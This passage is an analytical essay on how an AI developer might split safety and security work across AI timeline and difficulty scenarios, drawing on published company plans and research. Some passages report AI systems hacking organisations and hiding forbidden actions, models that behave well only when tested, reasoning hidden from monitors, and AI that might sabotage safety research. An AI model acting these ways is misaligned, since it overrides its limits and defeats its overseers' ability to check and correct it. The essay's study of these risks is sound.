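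His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median ratio between those amounts was 3, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, so work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

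His colleagues' estimates varied too much to settle the matter. Their estimates of the ratio of total work on the two problems ranged from 1.4 to 30. The probabilities are also out of date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He therefore considers arrival within 20 years more likely than not. With equal odds and the other ratios unchanged, both models would favour early work, by factors of 15 and 3. But the other ratios have surely also changed since 2015, because many more people now work on the early problem.

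The other main argument is that a developer can act again if AI arrives late. Suppose it has $1 billion for preparation this year and will have another $1 billion next year. For simplicity, assume that self-improvement either arrives at the end of this year, with probability 0.3, or not at all, and that the scenarios have equal weights. Next year's money can then help only in scenarios in which AI arrives later. To give self-improvement 30% of the combined $2 billion, the developer has to spend $600 million on it this year, which is 60% of this year's budget.

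### What slow work is worth

That calculation assumes the developer loses nothing by putting off work on the later scenarios. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), explains why delay can be harmful. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. People who are trained early can use their training for more years. Money can earn a return, and a new recruit can recruit others. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in stages, so hiring ten times as many people at the end can't replace an early start, though Ord is least certain about this reason.

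He also gives a reason to wait. People see distant problems poorly, and may spend years on the wrong risk or on something that better tools would later make easy. He thinks specific research done decades early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as it would be later.

The two-year example can include both effects. Suppose it would take *k* dollars next year to replace a dollar spent on the later scenarios now. The best share for self-improvement this year is then 0.3 + 0.3/*k*, up to 100%.

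| Value of spending now on the later scenarios, compared with next year (*k*) | Self-improvement's share of this year's budget |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 100% |
| The same | 60% |
| Twice as much | 45% |
| Ten times as much | 33% |

A developer could reasonably aim its specific research at early arrival while still spending money on training staff, recruiting and starting new fields in case AI arrives later. But Ord's tenfold figures are guesses for a wait of 25 to 35 years, and a delay of one year would rarely matter as much. A stock market investment, for example, might take two or three decades to double in real value.

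Growth in the developer's resources can be a reason for or against giving early scenarios extra weight. If its budget will double next year regardless of what it does now, there will be plenty of money to prepare for later scenarios, and this year's budget should lean further towards self-improvement. But if that growth depends on training people and building teams now, that work needs money this year.

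By 2026, Ord had come to think that people preparing for AI might be neglecting slow projects. In *Broad Timelines* he gives the example of a book that would take about five years to have any effect. He sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he would accept even a 50% loss of expected value for a project with ten times the impact of the alternative.

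This discount can be too small, because it includes only the chance that a project finishes too late. Suppose the illustrative developer has so far spent equally on each scenario. A project that would finish too late to help in the self-improvement scenario keeps 70% of its value if scenarios are weighted only by probability, but only half if they also get the weights of 1, 2 and 4. It would then have to be twice as good as a quick project to be worth choosing. Ord accepts that neglect makes early work more valuable, but guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

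AI may shorten slow projects. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* proposes starting long-term research now so that AI agents can take it over in a couple of years. The agents would take over the work only if the company's leaders already respected it, so its researchers need to win credibility early. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an optimistic estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which AI makes safety work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. With half the benefit lost to delays, that would add about six years' worth of work.

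A developer shouldn't rely on getting those six years. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities work has clearer measures of success. The forecast rests on about a week's thought, but the reasoning is plausible. Companies might also use the AI for work other than safety. Introducing his interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin observes that no company has committed to moving a stated fraction of its AI labour to safety when the time comes.

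### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer treat the timing of spending as an investment problem. An imaginary funder starts with about $4 billion and can save it, spend it on safety research, or spend it on influencing how companies develop AI. The chance that AGI goes well rises with effort along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, with a range where the paper gives more than one figure.

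| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Actual funders were spending at most about 3%. Difficulty has opposite effects on spending at the two ends of the table. When safety is hard, a funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve at all if AGI is near, but can save until it has enough money to get there if AGI is far off.

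In this model, a funder that expects AGI soon should rarely save its money in case AGI comes late. Saving makes sense only when the chance of success now is slim, big gains are possible within a few decades, and influence stays affordable or matters little. A funder that expects AGI late should still sometimes spend quickly, mainly when research can't replace influence and influence will soon fade or become more expensive. Cook and Corlouer guess that influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may lose their lead.

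The percentages deserve little trust. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model also does a poor job of accounting for research by people outside the funder's control. Saving has its own risk. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the paper appeared.

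### What happens after a disaster is avoided

MacAskill and Taylor think the usual argument for giving early arrival extra weight leaves out how good the future would be without an AI takeover. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good that future would be. They estimated how good it would be if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

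Taylor and MacAskill both gave the highest value to the case where powerful AI arrives in 2035. Taylor put it 29% above the 2027 case, and MacAskill put it 54% above. Lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore be worth about as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. They think very early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people seize power, while very late arrival gives authoritarian governments more influence.

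Each of these numbers is the product of four subjective probabilities, and the authors say that making the estimates on another day could have put 2027 ahead. The table in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the note's forum edition, also has an arithmetic error. It gives 0.14 for 2045, but Taylor's four probabilities multiply to about 0.16. Correcting this narrows 2035's lead over 2045 from 93% to about 75% without changing the order. Even so, a developer that counts only how much risk it can remove will tend to give too much weight to scenarios in which powerful AI arrives early.

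Forethought's advice also varies with the resource. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on early arrival. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2028, and AI workers might later give them far more to fund. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively focus on 2045.

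A developer could assign many of its experienced researchers to problems they might solve within a year, while spending money on training programmes and outside institutions that would mature in the 2030s. Different teams can specialise in different timelines, as Ord recommends, so no team has to plan for every date.

### Why a company is different

Most of this work is written for charities and individuals, who have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder has no effect on the timing. But a leading developer can make powerful AI arrive sooner. Some preparations for self-improvement have this effect, such as giving AI more of the research to do so that the company can learn to supervise it.

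The hedged plan from earlier, for example, earns 75 points under compounding gains and 50 under self-improvement. Suppose a preparation project moves three percentage points of probability from compounding gains to self-improvement, raising the latter from 0.30 to 0.33. This lowers the plan's expected payoff by 0.03 × 25, or 0.75 points, so the project is worthwhile only if it raises the payoff under self-improvement by more than about 2.3 points. Under the maximum build, which earns 60 and 100, the same shift raises the expected payoff by 1.2 points. A developer that has already bet on early arrival therefore has a financial reason to bring it about, even though people outside the company would share the danger.

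A developer can also use its influence to gain time. Another reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that people worried about early arrival do too much safety research and too little to delay powerful AI. Unlike a foundation, which can only campaign for delay, a developer can slow its own work, though the time gained depends on whether its rivals slow down too.

A company must also survive to act later. A foundation that spends 35% of its money in a year and turns out to be wrong still has 65%, but a company that borrows to prepare for early arrival could go bankrupt. Ord suggests that by 2035 a bubble may have burst and driven out the first movers that overextended themselves. He also considers it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact, because feeling foolish about a wasted project doesn't mean that choosing it was a bad decision. That is good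 advice for a researcher choosing a five-year project, but a company should apply leverage weights only to money it could lose and still pay its bills.

A developer's profits may also depend on when powerful AI arrives. Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to be worth most if it arrives soon, because later arrival leaves time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them. Ord adds that the first company to set off rapid self-improvement could gain a lead equal to many years of progress. A developer may therefore have a financial reason, unrelated to safety, to give early scenarios extra weight. If it used the same weights for profit and safety, it might spend the extra money for early scenarios on reaching self-improvement first and count that as preparation.

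The company's cash reserves need another set of weights, because a dollar helps most when the company is short of money. Suppose a reserve dollar mattered four times as much in a stall, and twice as much under compounding gains, as it did under self-improvement. The logarithmic rule would then give the stall 38% of the money set aside for financial protection, compounding gains 48% and self-improvement 14%. The same company could still sensibly assign half its preparation staff to self-improvement.

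## How should safety and security work be divided among the scenarios?

After a developer decides how many people should prepare for each scenario, it has to decide what they will work on. That depends on both how fast AI improves and how hard it is to make AI safe.

### Anthropic's portfolio of safety research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early and unusually detailed public account of how a developer could divide its safety research among several scenarios. Anthropic thought that making AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. It split that range into three scenarios and planned different work for each.

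| Case | How hard safety is | Anthropic's work | Its duty to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing training methods are largely sufficient | Reduce misuse and speed up beneficial uses | Help policymakers with job losses and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Identify risks and find safer ways to train models | Spread the methods that work |
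| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail | Sound the alarm so that governments and others can stop such systems |

A company in the optimistic case can build and sell ever better models with few ethical concerns, while in the pessimistic case it must not build them at all. Anthropic therefore made it a top priority to find out which case it was in. It divided its safety research between developing better training methods and looking for flaws in them. The search for flaws matters more the harder the problem turns out to be, because only convincing proof of failure would persuade others to stop.

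The pessimistic case can look like the easy one until models become very powerful. Suppose a developer gives the easy case a probability of 0.3, the intermediate case 0.5 and the pessimistic case 0.2, and its newest model then passes every safety test. The developer might put the chance of that result at 0.9 in the easy case and 0.5 in the intermediate case. The chance might also be 0.9 in the pessimistic case, because a deceptive model could recognise the tests and behave well during them. By Bayes' rule, the perfect score raises the probability of the pessimistic case from 0.20 to about 0.26.

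Suppose researchers can also look inside the model for signs of deception, and that they would find none 95% of the time in the optimistic case, 90% in the intermediate case and 40% in the pessimistic case. Finding none would then lower the probability of the pessimistic case to 0.13. These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic made what it called "a big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that people can follow.

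Anthropic did not say how much money or how many people each scenario should get. It also said it was not very attached to its research plans and expected to move resources quickly as it learned more.

### Combining difficulty with speed

Anthropic's cases don't specify how long a developer has to do the work. Combining them with the three scenarios for capability growth gives nine situations, each with a different priority.

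| | Stall | Compounding gains | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | Limit misuse of present models | Help governments keep up with economic change | Prevent theft of the models and seizures of power |
| Safety is hard but possible | Do slow, fundamental research | Improve and retest methods with each new model | Use methods that are ready, and check AI's safety work closely |
| Safety is nearly impossible | Find out, while there is time | Convince others before models become too powerful | Stop, and get others to stop |

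If difficulty and speed were independent, the developer could multiply their probabilities. The middle cell would be the most likely, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the bottom right cell would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The rate of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe are probably not independent, because a hard problem becomes impossible if there is too little time to solve it. Safety research that takes five years might be manageable if progress stalls, but it would come too late if AI takes over research in two years. Suppose that half of the hard but possible cases run out of time under self-improvement. The chance of facing self-improvement without a way to make it safe then rises from 0.06 to 0.135. A developer can reduce that chance by finishing safety work sooner or by slowing its capability research.

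### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) derives Google DeepMind's safety priorities from assumptions about how AI will develop. This makes the plan easier to criticise, since anyone can ask what would happen if an assumption failed.

| Assumption | What it leads Google DeepMind to do | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
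| Present methods continue | Protect models trained roughly as today's are | A successful approach that makes little use of learning |
| AI can exceed human ability | Use AI to help supervise AI | A lasting halt near the level of the best people |
| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Favour measures it can put in place quickly | Strong evidence that powerful AI is decades away |
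| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Give AI more of the safety work | Research becoming harder faster than AI speeds it up |
| Progress is roughly continuous | Prepare for the next few steps and defer the rest | Large, frequent or very general jumps in ability |

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime", meaning that a developer could apply its measures to existing models at short notice. Their plan excludes more fundamental research, which might take many years but bring greater benefits. That is sensible if powerful AI might arrive by 2030, but if progress stalls for a long time, the excluded research could turn out to have been the better investment.

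The assumption about acceleration rests on a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is

θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

where θ is a constant, β reflects how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and λ how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so *I* = *cA*, where *c* is the stock of chips. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It keeps rising if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and falls if the ratio is below 1.

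The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated the ratio at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out the need for experiments makes the model overestimate acceleration, while holding the number of chips fixed makes it underestimate acceleration. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

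The plan depends most on the assumption of continuity, because it lets Google DeepMind postpone work on dangers such as models whose goals change as they learn during use, AI that edits its own weights, and superintelligence. The plan can tolerate some surprises, as long as they are rare, each affects only a narrow set of abilities, and no model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.

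But Shah and colleagues assume that progress is continuous relative to compute and research effort, not calendar time. Suppose warning signs of a danger appear one model generation in advance, generations come six months apart, and the protection takes four months to build. The developer has two months to spare. If AI makes research three times as fast, a generation takes two months but the protection still takes four, so it arrives two months late, even though each step in ability is no larger than before. The plan therefore works under self-improvement only if safety research speeds up too.

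### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

Anthropic has since changed its big bet. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that the company's interpretability team had spent the past year shifting from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

A team that expected powerful AI soon would make the same choice, but several of Lindsey's reasons concern present models. Claude and other AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to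 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

That second problem also affects Google DeepMind's approach, which relies on safety measures that can be put in place quickly. Reading models' written reasoning is one of the easiest of these, so the approach becomes weaker if models stop writing down what matters.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. The fact that two leading teams reached the same conclusion suggests that they were responding to slow progress in the older programme as well as greater worry about time. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is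 easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

The team gains practice on real incidents and protection that could be ready before self-improvement, but it risks losing the chance of a much stronger guarantee. Amodei had earlier written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. If progress stalled for ten years, a team that had kept to that goal might have reached it. A team that had spent those years on successive 18-month projects might have good monitors but still be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive.

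The loss from giving up the older goal also depends on how close it was. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that it may be much closer than most researchers think. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers would have to untangle a network before studying it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this conclusion to ordinary design flaws in one early image model, where almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. With common improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

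Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing why a model acted as it did. But it is a good reason for a developer not to close the long-term programme entirely. Anthropic's team, for example, still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. A few specialists could maintain the expertise at little cost, and the developer could add more people if progress slowed or their methods began to work.

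### What became of OpenAI's 20%, and what developers disclose now

Outsiders can see when developers change their safety priorities, but it is much harder to learn how many resources those priorities receive. The best-known figure is from July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to "superalignment", its project to control AI much more capable than people. The project's first goal was to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human one.

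The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised amount.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of a fixed amount. By OpenAI's figures, it had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. The promised amount could have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A developer that wants such a promise to work as a hedge should say what the percentage refers to, when the team can use the capacity,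 and who may refuse its requests.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported a different 20% figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. It is the approximate extra compute used by the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Detectors that need little compute examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, and varies with the type of work. If that inference used 30% of the company's compute, for example, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

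| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Why it doesn't give safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January | It is a growth rate |
| OpenAI | Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it covers | The cost depends on how much OpenAI monitors |
| Anthropic | More than 100 further technical staff moving to safety and security | It leaves out those already there |
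| Anthropic | A "substantial fraction" of its efforts goes to AI risks | It has no number |

OpenAI also says that safety and alignment gained more working weeks than any of its other major research areas, and that this growth sped up after its response to the Hugging Face attack. This suggests that the incident did more than earlier warnings to shift resources toward safety.

Anthropic's latest transfer, in November, was more deliberate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of people, mostly from its teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first stage of training) and inference. It then began moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. These engineers know the systems they will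 have to protect, so they could be useful sooner than new recruits, though some will need time to learn security or alignment research.

Amodei's reasons also show that a safety budget is hard to judge unless the developer knows how fast capabilities are advancing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could catch up. If safety staff double while capabilities advance three times as fast, safety may still fall behind.

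A company would have trouble calculating an exact share even if it wanted to publish one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research, but others have disputed that. A developer could double its reported safety spending by changing what it counts as safety. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the working weeks spent on named projects, or the time taken to fix a known weakness, than from a single percentage.

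### What to do now and what to leave for AI

A developer can sort its safety work by when it will pay off and who could do it.

| Type of work | Examples | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in every scenario | Testing for dangerous abilities, information security, incident response | Now, up to the level the present models require |
| Slow to complete | Secure computing clusters, fundamental research, training specialists | Start now, before the need is certain |
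| Cheaper with better AI | Writing code for experiments, building test data, finding and fixing routine bugs | Do what is urgent, and prepare to hand over the rest |

The work in the top row is worth paying for in every scenario, even a stall, because existing models have already caused the kind of incident it addresses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at four developers between July and September 2026. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. A company needs good records to discover such cases and a practised team to respond in days instead of months.

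Testing also helps a developer plan for when protection will be needed. Shah and colleagues recommend setting a test score that marks each dangerous level of ability, forecasting when models will reach it, and having protection ready by then. They also give the testers who attack the protection extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how it works, because a real attacker might spend far more effort than a test team can.

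Some security work belongs in the second row. Google DeepMind wants fewer people to have access to a model's weights on their own, which requires building tools that let researchers train and study a model without that access. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Both projects change how hundreds of people work, so a developer couldn't complete them in the few weeks after an alarming test result.

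Waiting is most tempting for the work in the third row. Anthropic already uses Claude to write its replacement software faster, and Mathur reports that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. If so, a developer that spends $10 million on a safety project today might be wasting $9 million.

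Shah and colleagues expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, but they treat automation as a way to speed up that work rather than as its main goal. A model with bad goals could sabotage the research, and people would need efficient ways to check results that they could not have produced themselves. AI might also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. They expect similar speedups at first, because both kinds of research involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets, but they don't know whether that will last.

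Suppose the $10 million project would cost $1 million with better AI, but the developer would lose $100 million if that help came too late or proved untrustworthy. Waiting saves $9 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 9%. If self-improvement has a 30% chance of happening, and AI's help has a 50% chance of failing in that scenario, the risk is already 15% and the developer should do the project now. If the possible loss were $50 million, the limit would be 18% and the developer could wait.

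As with OpenAI's goal for March 2028, AI's help is least dependable when the developer needs it most. Relying on it makes the most sense when safety is hard but possible, because people can then make a moderately capable model safe enough to work on the next one.

A developer can prepare for that without committing all its resources to it. It can write down open problems in a form that AI agents could work on, build tools for checking their answers, and plant deliberate errors to see whether its reviewers notice. With 200 safety and security staff, it might assign 100 to work that is useful in every scenario, 70 to slow research, and 30 to preparing to hand work over to AI agents. If self-improvement began to look more likely, it could move 40 people from slow research to monitoring AI and checking its work. If progress stalled, it could move most of the 30 to fundamental research. It should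 leave the first 100 in place in both cases.

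## What evidence should make a developer change its plan?

A developer that intends to reassign staff "if self-improvement starts to look more likely" may never do it, because nobody has to say when that moment has come. A trigger removes the ambiguity. It names an observation, the person who must decide, the action that follows and the time the action takes. The illustrative developer might begin with these three:

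| Observation | Who decides | Action | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two medium-sized training runs in a row bring less than half the forecast gain | Head of research | Turn down optional compute and move chips to customers | 3 months |
| Customers fill over 90% of serving capacity for two months | Head of finance | Order the next block of chips | 18 months |
| AI completes one research project in 16 without help | Chief executive | Rebuild security and monitoring for research led by AI | 12 months |

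It also helps to have the action begin automatically after 30 days unless the named person cancels it in writing, so a busy executive can't stop it by doing nothing.

### One lead time early

Suppose a developer would be in danger once AI could finish a month-long software project, about 160 hours of a person's work, and its defences would take a year to build. If the developer waits to start building them until AI finishes such a project, the defences will be a year late.

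If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year. The trigger therefore belongs at one eighth of the level of concern, or 20-hour tasks. If the doubling time is two months, there are six doublings, and the trigger belongs at one sixty-fourth, or tasks of two and a half hours. In general, for a level of concern *L*, a response time *T* and a doubling time *d*, the trigger belongs at

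*L* × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

| Response time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 57 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 months | 113 hours | 80 hours |

The response time has to include the time spent noticing and deciding. A developer that tests its models every three months and takes a month to decide needs 16 months in total to respond, so at the slower rate it should set its trigger at one sixteenth of the level of concern.

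If progress accelerates, a trigger that once left enough time to prepare can come too late. Suppose AI reaches the 20-hour mark and the doubling time then falls from four months to two. AI reaches the level of concern after six months, when the defences are only half built, and is at eight times that level by the time they are ready. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is a change of about this size. A developer should therefore recalculate its triggers whenever it revises its estimate of the pace.

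Setting every trigger very early can make the developer respond too soon or unnecessarily. A trigger at one sixty-fourth of the level of concern would start the response two years before AI reaches that level if the doubling time stays at four months, and needlessly if progress stalls. It is often better to shorten the time the response takes. If the developer designs its new security system and signs the contracts in advance, so that only two months' work remains, it can wait until AI is at half the level of concern, even at the faster rate.

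### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose a false alarm costs the developer $1 billion in delays and needless work. The table compares three versions of a trigger for self-improvement, which has its usual starting probability of 0.3. The last three columns give each version's average cost in billions of dollars, depending on how much the developer loses if it fails to detect self-improvement.

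| Version | Chance of missing self-improvement | Chance of a false alarm otherwise | A miss costs $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Moderate | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.27 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 0.09 | 0.31 | 3.01 |

The sensitive version is clearly best when a miss costs $20 billion, even though about half of its alarms would be false. Managers should tell staff to expect false alarms, or people will start to ignore them all. The strict version is better only when a miss is cheap.

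Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution if the feared loss is large enough. The losses from caution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. One partial remedy is to estimate the losses from false alarms. Another is to use two triggers, an early one for cheap steps such as hiring and drafting plans, and a later one for expensive steps such as stopping a training run.

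### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of observations that should make planners reconsider any plan based on long timelines: AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A company would have to settle several details before it could use either.

It is unclear whether the weeks in a multiweek project are the AI's working time or a person's. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. A programmer might need weeks to do the same work. AI passed this trigger in 2025 if the weeks are a person's, but was nowhere near it if they are the AI's. A usable trigger would specify a set of projects, the time that skilled people took on them, the share AI must finish and how much help it may have.

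A trigger for AI's share of research is harder still to set. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code, but by the company's count of research work done from start to finish, its share was about a quarter in August. Suppose a developer uses the second measure, treats 50% as its level of concern and needs a year to respond. If the share doubles every four months, the trigger should be about 6%, which is the one project in 16 in the table of triggers above. Anthropic's share went from almost nothing to a quarter within months, so a developer could pass 6% between two quarterly reviews. The doubling rule also becomes unreliable at high shares, because a share can't exceed 100%.

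Sarma and colleagues do not want either observation to trigger an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people later dispute their meaning, and the right response depends on circumstances. These are good reasons for a government not to commit itself to automatic responses. But a company has more control over its own measurements, and its need is more urgent, so it can reasonably automate the steps that are easy to reverse and require a prompt review for the rest.

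They also advise matching the trigger to the decision, so a developer should tie security to test results and compute orders to sales.

### Company safety frameworks as sets of triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) tie safeguards to what each developer's models can do. The table gives their triggers for AI-driven research.

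| Developer | Observation | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Ambitious security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment checks, and a public report with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI does research at a superhuman level, or new model generations take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
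| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has pushed progress well above historical rates | Stronger protection of model weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Stronger protection still |

Of the responses discussed here, only OpenAI's stops development, but the speed test that can trigger it comes late. The test looks for a new model generation taking a fifth of the time it used to, and OpenAI's example was about four weeks. At that pace, a safeguard that took a year to build would be thirteen generations behind if work on it began only when the test was met. The "High" level gives some earlier warning.

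Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. According to its update log, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two in 2025, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. In the 2026 policy, it kept only the acceleration threshold, which would be reached later, though it added a separate threshold for models that could carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic also says in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Under the lead-time rule, they are necessary because several planned responses are slow.

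Anthropic reports on its risks every three to six months. If a model's abilities double every four months, they could grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. An April update let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. This is a useful check on the evidence, but the company still decides whether to continue.

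### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were firmer. Under one version, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did.

The February 2026 rewrite ended that. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. For AI that automates research, those measures include security strong enough to stop thieves backed by the most capable states, and controls that would stop even Anthropic's chief executive from misusing the models. They also include a strong argument that the models have no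 dangerous goals, assuming that AI may have tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused and the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said it couldn't specify in advance which tests would show that a threshold had been passed.

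The argument is fairly strong when applied to pausing, because a developer that stops training may only lose its place to another developer. It is weaker when applied to security, because protecting the weights prevents theft whatever rivals do.

The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a developer loosens a commitment when it can no longer easily show that it is complying, the commitment weakens just when it might start to restrict what the developer does.

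Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third, but then released a model under the third level without fully doing so. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that it had defined the abilities that would require the fourth level. The original promise had also covered the warning signs to test for, which Anthropic still had not defined.

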